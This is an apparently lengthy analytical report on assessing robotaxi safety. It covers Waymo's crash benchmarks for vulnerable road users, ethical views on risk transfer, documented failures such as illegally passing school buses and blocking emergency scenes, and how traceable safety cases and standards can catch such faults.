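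The study covered too few miles to show an improvement, whatever the result. Human drivers would have had no cyclist crashes over that distance 8 per cent of the time, so even a perfect record could have been luck. If Waymo's cars hit cyclists twice as often as human drivers do, the study would still have had about a three in five chance of missing it. Federal reports also include very minor contacts with cyclists that police data tend to miss, which makes Waymo look worse in the comparison. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that Waymo's cars are more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers are, nor any assurance that they are safer.

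Waymo's later count of nine cyclist injury crashes, against 65 expected, is much stronger evidence. This is an 86 per cent reduction, with a range of about 74 to 94 per cent after allowing for chance. The result would be compatible with no improvement only if the expected figure were nearly four times too high.

Whether Waymo is clearly safer than human drivers for cyclists depends on the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles, while the IIHS found 0.05 police-reported crashes of any severity. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 14 crashes with cyclists over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's nine is not clearly fewer than that. Applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises the 14 to 20. The table applies both benchmarks to Waymo's record, with 95 per cent intervals that allow only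 for chance.

| Road user | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Reduction | Expected, corrected IIHS rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) | 34 | 79% (57–92%) |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) | 20 | 55% (15–80%) |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% (63–92%) | 20 | 60% (22–83%) |

The IIHS rate is probably too low for the streets Waymo uses, because it includes suburbs where few people cycle. It also covers a different mix of cities. But it includes some human crashes that injured nobody, which makes Waymo look slightly better by comparison. An assessor can reasonably conclude that pedestrians are much safer around these cars than around human drivers. Cyclists are probably safer too, but how much safer depends heavily on the benchmark. A city with many cyclists should ask for a benchmark based on its own streets.

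### Who gains least from fewer rear-end crashes

Waymo's advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo reports 88 that caused an injury, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected. At intersections, it reports 96 per cent fewer. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of its cars' remaining injury crashes.

A large average safety gain can be unevenly distributed. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo only 40 per cent less often, and the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no improvement. People travelling ahead of a Waymo have therefore gained more than its passengers or the people driving behind it. There is no sign that anyone's risk has risen, so this is not risk transfer.

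A fleet that braked too sharply could transfer risk to other drivers. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that are rear-ended twice as often as ordinary cars, with the driver behind blamed every time. A safety record that counted only crashes where the robotaxi was at fault would leave these out. Jang found that robotaxis were stationary in 52 per cent of the more serious rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars. This is evidence against the idea that robotaxis get hit because they stop so often, but it doesn't rule out sharp braking as a cause, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit.

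### Children and people with darker skin

Koopman and Widen list other groups who might be worse off, including children, road workers, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. Crash records are a poor way to check whether they are. Waymo's categories separate pedestrians from cyclists but not children from adults, and seven pedestrian injury crashes would be too few to divide anyway. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation of a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A single crash can reveal a fault but isn't enough to estimate a rate.

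Detection tests can give an answer much sooner. The developer would test the system on children and adults, and on people with lighter and darker skin, at the same distances and in the same light, and count how many it misses in each group. If it missed 2 per cent of adults and 4 per cent of children, a test with about 1,100 of each would usually reveal the difference.

A car that misses a child in one camera image may still avoid hitting her, because it takes many images a second and may have other sensors. The assessor should therefore ask at what distance the complete system reliably detects each person and starts to brake. Human drivers also find small children harder to see, so worse detection of children is a risk transfer only if the system puts them in more danger than the drivers it replaces.

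### Three ways to judge a transfer

If the tests find a group that is worse off, whether to refuse permission is an ethical judgment that the assessor cannot resolve by collecting more data. Three common ethical views can be applied to the same invented numbers, which fit Goodall's case. In a region of 10 million people, 8 million ride in cars and also walk, while 2 million only walk. Each group accounts for half of pedestrian deaths.

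| | Human drivers | Autonomous vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants killed per year | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Pedestrians killed per year | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Yearly deaths per million people who ride and walk | 275 | 156 |
| Yearly deaths per million people who only walk | 100 | 125 |

Someone who counts total harm would deploy the vehicles, because 900 more people survive each year and every life matters equally. Refusing would protect 100 pedestrians, but 1,000 other people would die. The usual objection is that the pedestrians who die get nothing in return for the extra risk and were never asked to accept it.

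On the second view, each person must be able to expect a lower risk than before. The 8 million people who ride and walk can, because their overall risk has fallen by 43 per cent even though walking has become more dangerous. The 2 million who only walk face a 25 per cent higher risk, so the deployment is unacceptable on this view. The objection concerns only people who never ride, since pedestrians who also ride are safer overall. Goodall's case would be acceptable if everyone rode enough to lower their overall risk. The deployment would also be acceptable if the region improved its crossings enough to bring the risk for people who only walk below its old level.

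The third view gives priority to people who are already most exposed to danger. In Goodall's figures, American pedestrians die at about 50 times the rate of car occupants per mile travelled, so someone with this view might give a pedestrian's death more weight. In Goodall's case, deployment still does more good than harm unless one pedestrian's death counts for more than ten occupants' deaths. In the school-bus case, about 39,000 other people survive but 19,500 more children die, so deployment does more harm than good once a child's death counts for more than two other deaths. A person who gives vulnerable road users three times the usual weight would accept deployment in Goodall's case and reject it in the school-bus case.

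Under the priority view, the case for deployment depends largely on how exposure is measured, which the view leaves open. If it is measured by yearly risk instead of risk per mile, the people who ride are the most exposed group in the table, at 275 deaths per million compared with 100, so the view would favour deployment.

Judging Waymo's published results does not require choosing between these views. Total injuries are lower, and so are injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, with the largest reduction for pedestrians. The views would conflict if a more detailed breakdown showed that some group was worse off.

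### A veto for every group

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an independent expert group published by the European Commission, makes twenty recommendations, with actions for manufacturers, policymakers and others (AIhub, 2020). The first, as Koopman and Widen summarise it, is that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The fifth is that vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. A car might do this by giving cyclists more room than it needs to for its own safety.

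The European rule against raising any category's risk is stricter than requiring a lower risk for each person. It would block Goodall's case even if every pedestrian also rode in the cars and faced less risk overall. Koopman and Widen's condition is somewhat weaker because it rules out a net transfer of risk only onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. Suppose a fleet slightly raised the risk to drivers who follow other cars too closely. The European rule would forbid this if those drivers counted as a category, while Koopman and Widen's condition could allow it.

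Letting every group veto a deployment that raises its risk could block large gains. If the groups are defined narrowly enough, at least one will nearly always face more risk, such as the residents of a quiet street that robotaxis start using as a short cut. Koopman and Widen accept that limiting risk transfer arguably limits the safety benefit too. Koopman's wording, "no substantive increase of risk to an identifiable road user demographic", avoids the most trivial vetoes but leaves the assessor to decide which increases are substantive.

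The number of lives lost to a veto depends on the alternatives. If the only choice in Goodall's case is to deploy the vehicle or keep human drivers, refusing means 900 more deaths a year. But suppose engineers can make the car slow down near crossings, so that it saves 700 occupants and 50 pedestrians a year compared with human drivers. Insisting on this version means 150 more deaths a year than deploying the original, but no group is worse off than with human drivers. If the change takes two years and the assessor allows nothing in the meantime, another 1,800 people die during the delay. An assessor who finds a transfer should therefore ask what would remove it, how long that would take, and whether the vehicle could meanwhile work on roads where few people walk.

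Developers can also transfer risk deliberately when they program how a car behaves in an unavoidable crash. Koopman and Widen suggest letting the car reduce harm in any way that does not endanger someone who was previously safe. It could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit that this may not minimise deaths, and the German ethics commission accepted that reducing the number of innocent victims might sometimes be justified. Such crashes should be a small fraction of the total, so the rule would cause few extra deaths, which makes it easier to defend than a veto over a whole deployment.

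## Checking for failures a careful human would have avoided

A fleet can lower the risk to every group of road users and still drive past stopped school buses while children are getting off. Waymo's cars did so repeatedly in 2025, and this didn't affect their crash rate because the cars hit no one.

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. A fleet that made 25 such passes would have a 99.75 per cent chance of injuring no children, so a lack of injuries would be almost no evidence that the passes were safe. Crash rates also leave out most indirect harm, such as the delay to an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Austin has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic, near misses and ignored police directions. The city recorded only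 two crashes involving such cars in 2024.

Computers can also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as following a sensible rule when any driver would see that it doesn't apply. Documented failures include breaking traffic laws, misreading emergency scenes, making a terrible decision after a crash, and a fleet stalling during a power cut.

### Driving past school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the arm had retracted. The cause was a flawed software update, as Cummings had suspected, and Waymo described it in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed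 how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it could classify a car waiting for a stopped bus as obstructing the bus, and move the car off to clear the road.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus while students were getting off. The car passed the bus's crossing arm near the students, then its stop arm on the other side. NHTSA (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. Austin's school district then reported 19 such incidents, including one in which a student was still in the road.

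The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to ask whether the company had stopped operating during those hours and whether it would issue a recall. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received a fix.

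### Emergency scenes, roadworks and floods

On 1 March 2026 a gunman in downtown Austin killed three people and injured 15 others. A Waymo blocked the street as paramedics tried to reach the scene, and the ambulance driver had to find another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. Emergency officials said the delay had no significant effect on patient care. It could have been more serious if the other route had been longer.

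NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars on 8 July, describing "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", ISO 21448's term for a shortcoming in the design itself. It summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

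The letter also rejected calling emergency scenes "edge cases", meaning situations too rare or extreme for ordinary design to cover. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had used that term for the Atlanta school bus incident. An individual driver may seldom encounter an emergency scene, but a fleet covering millions of miles a week will encounter many.

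California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that police in California can now cite autonomous vehicle companies for their cars' traffic violations. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

Roadworks have caused similar trouble. In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because, according to NHTSA, their software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone "and continue driving at speed". *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said his car sped up among construction signs and lights with police in the distance. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer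 had to swerve in front of a Waymo to make it slow down in the November encounter with the Highway Patrol that preceded California's freeway ban.

A third recall covered cars that could slow down for standing water on faster roads but then drive into it. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April. The company still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

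### Dragging a pedestrian

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. In Koopman's account, the robotaxi had accelerated toward the crosswalk on the assumption that the pedestrian would be gone by the time it arrived, and the human driver beside it had made the same mistake. The robotaxi detected the first collision but did not react until the pedestrian appeared in its lane several seconds later. It could have stopped in time, but only by reacting faster than an alert human. It hit the pedestrian at nearly full speed, then braked to a stop.

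The car then lost track of the pedestrian underneath it and, after a moment, began to pull over, dragging them along the street. As far as Koopman could tell, a passerby called the emergency services, and neither the car nor its support team did.

An inattentive human might have done much the same as the robotaxi up to the moment of impact. But Koopman reports that, according to the official account of the crash, no human driver would have started moving again, because a person would remember the collision and feel the wheels running over something large. A crash count would list this as one injury crash, started by another driver, whether the robotaxi stayed where it was or drove on. A simulation that tests whether the car avoids a collision would also miss what it does next. An assessor should test separately whether the car stays still after hitting someone, detects a person trapped beneath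 it and calls for help.

Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. The outcry was partly about Cruise's failure to be open about the dragging, so the response was not a judgement of the driving alone.

### Stalling in a power cut

A major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights. Lung and Carlson (2026) write in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars "froze and blocked other cars" because of the missing signals. Human drivers can treat a dead signal as an all-way stop, and if one hesitates, the others can usually get past, but cars that share software may all hesitate at the same time.

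Fleets that rely on remote staff can also fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. About seven people can handle the average load. If a power cut makes every car ask once every three minutes, the company needs about 270 people. Cars that cannot get an answer have to wait where they are, and each one makes the streets harder for the others to use.

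The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to San Diego the month before the power cut, so it could not have considered the failure. California's new authority to order a fleet out of an area would help only if the cars could still move. A developer can test for this failure by switching off many traffic signals at once in simulation and checking how many cars send help requests, how long they wait and which streets they block.

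### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) recorded that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several other double-parked vehicles were nearby. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later gave a slightly different account based on video. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once, and a remote assistant called the emergency services before directing it to the kerb. The NTSB has not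 yet determined the cause.

Waymo says its car slowed to less than 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model (quoted in Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If both figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that human driving, since energy rises with the square of speed.

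But the comparison assumes the simulated human was already driving at 17 mph. A careful person who saw a line of cars dropping off children might have slowed to 10 mph, and could not then have hit her at 14 mph even without braking. The model gives good reason to think the computer reacted faster than a person would have, but it does not establish whether the car was going too fast for the street. NHTSA is examining that question, including how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

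### Would a human have done better?

Koopman expects people who read about any serious crash to ask whether they would have avoided it. He thinks most will compare the robotaxi with their own driving, which they imagine is better than average. The company will get almost no credit for crashes its robotaxis prevented. After the Austin shooting, an onlooker filming the blocked ambulance said, "This is why we should not have self-driving cars."

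In his thought experiment, American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 40, but each of the 40 is a horror that no human driver would have caused. He accepts that some people would still defend such a system. But if robotaxis did all the driving and were only twice as safe as people, they would still be involved in about 55 deaths a day. Even if only one in 20 of those looked easy to avoid, the public would hear of nearly three such deaths every day. Koopman thinks people might become more forgiving if the cars proved 10 or 100 times safer. Mawakana, by contrast, has said she believes society will accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are transparent about safety.

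This is a prediction about acceptance, and Koopman admits that hindsight will distort people's judgements. Newspaper readers know the outcome and don't have to prove that they would have done better. An assessor can more fairly ask whether a specified careful driver, with the same view of the road and no knowledge of what was coming, would have avoided the failure. By that test, Cruise's robotaxi was wrong to drive off with someone underneath, but it didn't have to stop faster than a person could. Assessors also need to apply the test to events without injuries, because the public hears mostly about the ones with victims.

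### Negligence and defects

Under negligence law, courts already judge individual acts. A person is negligent if they harm someone by taking less care than a reasonable person would. The best surgeon in a hospital is still liable for leaving a swab inside a patient. Baron reports that a cyclist who was badly hurt in San Francisco has sued Waymo, claiming that one of its cars pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and a passenger opened a door into her path. If a court finds that the stop was careless and caused her injuries, Waymo's 86 per cent reduction in cyclist injury crashes will not be a defence.

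A computer has no state of mind, so people may disagree about whether to judge an autonomous car's driving or the engineers' work. Koopman and Widen would hold the driving to the standard that applies to a human driver. An injured person could then show that the car ran a red light without having to find the error in millions of lines of code.

Negligence claims usually need an injury, but federal law requires vehicle manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects and remedy them even if nobody has been hurt yet. NHTSA's stated concern in the school bus case was that unexpected or unlawful driving "may increase the risk of crash, injury, and property damage", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to issue a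 recall.

That decision makes sense because a faulty car should be compared with the same car after repair. Suppose a fleet injures 20 people where human drivers would injure 100, and five of the 20 injuries come from a fault that engineers can fix. The fleet is much safer than human drivers even without the repair, but leaving the fault in place hurts five people for no benefit. Someone who thinks only total harm matters should therefore want the recall as much as Koopman does, though the two may disagree about whether the cars should keep running until the repair is ready.

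### How well the school bus fix worked

Waymo has called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and says it is better than human drivers around school buses. It points out that human drivers in Austin were committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Its defenders can also cite the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which describes a Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passing the same bus at a stop on 12 January 2026. The Waymo was the first to stop, and four of the others passed the bus before it did, but only the Waymo became the subject of a federal investigation.

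The unequal scrutiny is partly justified. Investigating one human driver reveals little about other drivers, but about 3,000 Waymos were running the same software, so a fault found in one could affect all of them. Travis Pickford of the school district's police told the Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

A developer can, however, repair a whole fleet, which nobody can do with a population of drivers. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. In December its chief safety officer said the updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

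The district's counts can be used to test how complete the repair was. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) describes the district's letter of 20 November, School Transportation News gives the total for mid-January, and the Tribune gives the number of tickets by early March. Reuters's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. The number of school weeks in each period is approximate.

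| Period | School weeks | Illegal passes in Austin | Per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to 20 November 2025 | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 21 November to mid-January | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Mid-January to early March 2026 | 7 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Early March to early November | 20 or more | 0 cited | 0 |

The first fix made no clear difference. At the old rate, the district would have seen seven or eight passes on average in the five weeks after 20 November, and five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. Clear improvement came only after mid-January. Waymo had collected more data on the district's buses in December, which may have helped.

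One reason is that the original fault was only part of the problem. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it, but by 1 December the Austin district alone had issued 20. The pass on 12 January had a different cause. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. A software update aimed at the original fault could not have corrected that answer. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that remote helpers should have defined powers and that companies should log what they authorise. In this case, a useful limit would have been to bar assistants from releasing a car while its cameras still show an extended stop arm.

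The repair may also be less complete than Austin's figures suggest. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said that most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Most of Austin's happened before it, so the agency is presumably counting passes in other places or passes that drew no ticket. Austin's violations came to light because its buses carry cameras, so a lack of citations doesn't show that a company has stopped all the violations.

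Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers was doubtful in the autumn of 2025. If people in Austin committed 10,000 violations a year, that is about 280 per school week, and Waymo's 1.5 per week was roughly 0.5 per cent of that. Travis County, which contains most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024, which implies about 8 billion miles of driving a year at the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles. Waymo's entire Austin mileage up to June 2026 was only about 0.25 per cent of that, so its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses at least about twice as often per mile as people were. The estimate is crude, partly because it includes freeway miles, where drivers don't meet stopped school buses. Waymo's cars have illegally passed so few buses in Austin since January that the claim may well be true there now.

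The arguments for and against Waymo stopping during school hours were more evenly balanced than the district's anger suggests. If its Austin fleet drove a million miles a month, a third of them in those hours, an eight-week halt would have removed about 600,000 miles. By Waymo's own figures for Austin, human drivers covering that distance would have had one or two more injury crashes than Waymo's cars. The halt would have prevented perhaps a dozen illegal passes, each with a small chance of killing a child. Waymo could have kept more of the safety benefit by routing its cars away from streets with scheduled bus stops until it had shown that the repair worked.

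## Asking for a safety case that can be traced and checked

A software update introduced the school bus fault in Waymo's cars, and the fault never showed up in the crash figures. An assessor has to examine the developer's reasons for expecting the car to behave well in order to catch such a fault before it endangers children. Before launch there is no driving record, and after a change the old record may come from a different version of the system or a different place.

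Developers set out those reasons in a safety case. Lieu (2021), in slides for the driverless truck company Aurora, traces the method to the 1990 Cullen Report on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. Railways had a standard for safety cases by 2003, and autonomous vehicles had one by 2020.

### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case is structured as a tree, with its main claim at the top. That claim might be that a certain model of car, running a certain software version, is acceptably safe for carrying passengers on Austin's city streets. Because the claim specifies the vehicle, software version, use and place, nobody can use it to justify driving on freeways.

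Below the main claim, the developer lists the hazards and makes sub-claims about how the car avoids each one. The developer then divides these sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test or an analysis to support. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* describes a framework with hundreds of claims and sub-claims under five principles: the system should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

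Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* distinguishes product evidence, such as test results, from process evidence that the developer produced those results systematically and with independent review. A claim needs both, because a passed track test is weak evidence if engineers ran the test ten times and reported only the best result.

The claims must also cover more than driving. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides Waymo's case into three layers: architectural (the vehicle, sensors and computers), behavioural (how the vehicle drives) and operational (including maintenance and remote assistance).

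Developers also have to decide how much risk each claim allows. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" limits on risk from limits for particular scenarios. A positive risk balance is a global limit, while a limit on passing school buses applies to a particular scenario. A developer who meets the global limit must still meet the scenario limits.

Finally, the developer writes down its assumptions, for example that every school bus in the area has a stop arm or that remote assistants answer correctly. An assessor can then ask what would happen if one were false.

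### A branch worked through: the stopped school bus

A single branch shows how the parts connect. The figures here are invented, and the branch is not Waymo's own.

The hazard is that the car drives past a stopped school bus while a child is crossing. Engineers turn the Texas law on school buses into requirements that a test can fail:

- recognise the lights or the arm from at least 60 metres away;
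- stop before reaching the bus;
- stay still until the lights are off and the arm has folded back;
- let no other driving goal, and no remote instruction, release the car sooner.

The 60 metres comes from a calculation. A car at 35 mph travels about 8 metres in the half second before it starts to brake, and another 41 metres while slowing at 3 metres per second squared. That makes 49 metres, and the rest is a margin. Because the safety case includes the calculation, an assessor can object that some bus routes have 45 mph limits, where the car would need nearly 80 metres to stop.

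The developer also needs a measurable limit, such as one illegal pass per 10,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. Suppose the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses in a school week, and one in 10,000 illegal passes injures a child. A fleet at that limit would injure a child about once in 1,400 years. A fleet 50 times larger would do so about once in 28 years, so an assessor might want a stricter limit as the fleet grows.

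Simulation can cover tens of thousands of encounters, with different buses, low sun and parked vans that hide the stop arm, but it reveals only failures the simulator can reproduce. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want the safety case to document how the developer validated its simulator, sensor models and method of choosing scenarios.

Track tests use a real bus and a dummy child. By the zero-event formula, 300 runs without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the car fails less than once in 100 encounters. These runs are mainly useful for checking that the real car behaves like the simulated one.

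Proving on the road that the system meets the limit would take 30,000 encounters with school buses without an illegal pass. The full fleet would need 15 school weeks to reach that number, but a test fleet with safety drivers that met 100 buses a week would need more than eight school years. The assessor therefore has to base the launch decision on simulation, track tests and a limited amount of road driving.

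If the car fails a test involving school buses, the developer can repair the software, keep the car away from streets with school bus stops, or accept the risk. In Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company likewise resolves a risk, mitigates it, or has its Safety Review Board accept it. A finished safety case can therefore contain failed tests. An assessor should ask for a list of these failures that states who accepted each one and why.

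If the software changes, engineers have to work out which claims the change could affect and repeat the tests that support them. Version records make this possible. Aurora keeps them for software, vehicle hardware and driving logs, so engineers can reproduce a result and ensure each truck runs the version they tested.

### Where links go missing

Waymo's problems with school buses in Austin show where an assessor could look for gaps in a safety case. The August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. That description does not mention school buses, so an engineer who retested only prediction could have missed the danger. A fully traced case would have listed prediction among the functions that keep a car stationary at a school bus.

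Two sensible requirements also conflicted. In its recall report, published by NHTSA, Waymo explained that the repaired software no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. A car could pass a separate test of each requirement and still fail when both applied. The length of a test matters too, because the defect could, as Reuters reported, make a car drive past a bus after first slowing or stopping. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the defect.

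The violation of 12 January 2026 came from the operational layer, where a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer about the bus. Suppose that, in the invented branch, the car requests help at one bus in 50 and assistants are wrong one time in 100. Even if the software never made a mistake, the assistants' errors would cause one illegal pass in 5,000 encounters, twice the limit.

Waymo had tested its software with Austin's school buses the month before, as School Transportation News reported. Tests of how well a car recognises a bus provide no evidence about the people who advise the car. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not determined the cause, but an assessor could reasonably ask whether the tests included such buses and the longer stops they may make.

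### What the technical standards add

Four documents help an assessor see whether a developer has looked for such gaps. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that loses power as the car approaches the bus. The developer estimates the risk from each malfunction and uses it to set safety goals, which may lead the developer to add a backup camera or power supply.

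ISO 21448 covers shortcomings in the design itself. Low sun, for example, might hide the flashing lights from a camera that is working properly. The developer identifies hazards, sets acceptance criteria, searches for conditions that could trigger the hazards, changes the design where necessary, and tests both known and unknown scenarios. It then keeps monitoring the system in service.

Aurora uses this standard to sort scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the truck can handle them. Icy roads were known and unsafe, so the company kept its trucks off them. Dangers nobody has thought of are harder to address. Aurora gives the example of a developer who has never considered that a truck might carry wind turbine blades, and whose software tracks them badly. Engineers look for these gaps through brainstorming, simulation and driving, but they can't know how many remain.

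Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 also separates the acceptance criterion from the validation target. In the school bus branch, the criterion is at most one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters, and the target for road testing is 30,000 encounters without one. An assessor should check both, because a strict criterion is of little use if a bad system could easily meet the target.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety case as a whole, sets out what the argument for an autonomous product should cover but does not set a minimum standard of driving performance. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. A draft of it suggested that Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can prompt a person to take over, need about as much road testing as current driver assistance. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the usual calculation for higher levels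 of automation would require more test driving than is feasible, so the draft's suggestion needs some other justification.

Koopman and Widen note that American carmakers have historically not had to follow their industry's own safety standards. They reject the complaint that standards stifle innovation, because these standards require developers to analyse and reduce hazards without dictating the technology. The standards also require attention to common-cause failures, which can take many miles of driving to appear. But conformance is mainly evidence about the developer's process, and a company can follow every step and still set a poor safety limit for school buses.

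### Waymo's approval guidelines

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo published the twelve criteria it uses to approve a new release. These criteria also form the main branches of the company's safety case.

| Criterion | What Waymo judges | Comparison with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have found the hazards and reduced those above a risk target | None stated |
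| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack would be | None stated |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement | None stated |
| Collision avoidance testing | Response to conflicts that other road users start | Direct, with a behavioural model such as NIEON |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity | Direct, with adjusted human crash rates |
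| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and delays to others | None stated |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | None stated |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Indirect, through the two collision criteria |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury | None stated |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug | None stated |
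| Risk management | Risks left by missing or weak requirements | Indirect, through crash-rate benchmarks |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service | None stated |

Only two of the twelve criteria compare the system directly with human driving. Favarò and colleagues call choosing between average outcomes and behavior in single events a "false choice", and they use both. So the company with the longest driverless record does not treat a better average than human drivers as enough to release its own systems.

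Three groups inside the company take part in the release decision. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. It also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them for a release that falls short.

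The Safety Board decides both whether and how to deploy. It can rule out driving in dense fog, release the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's mileage, or allot less of that mileage to a city where performance is uncertain. These limits reduce the harm an undiscovered fault can do. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company repeats the analysis before it makes safety-relevant software updates, enters entirely new areas, or changes the vehicle platform.

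The board combines the results by judgement because Waymo has no way to add such different risks into one number. No criterion has formal priority, although Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a deployment. Koopman's standard is stricter because it requires a system to meet every threshold, while Waymo's board could let good results on some criteria outweigh a weak result on another.

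A practical argument for Waymo's flexibility is that strict limits could block many good releases. If each of twelve independent checks wrongly failed a good release 5 per cent of the time, 46 per cent of good releases would fail at least one. But a false alarm often only delays a release while engineers look again. That is a minor drawback when the hazard is as serious as passing a school bus, so an assessor could insist on a fixed limit there while leaving the board more discretion over, say, minor delays to traffic.

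The criteria can also conflict. A car that waits too long does badly on impeded progress, and one that moves too soon breaks the rules of the road. The school bus recall involved such a conflict, so the assessor should ask which criterion prevails in each situation.

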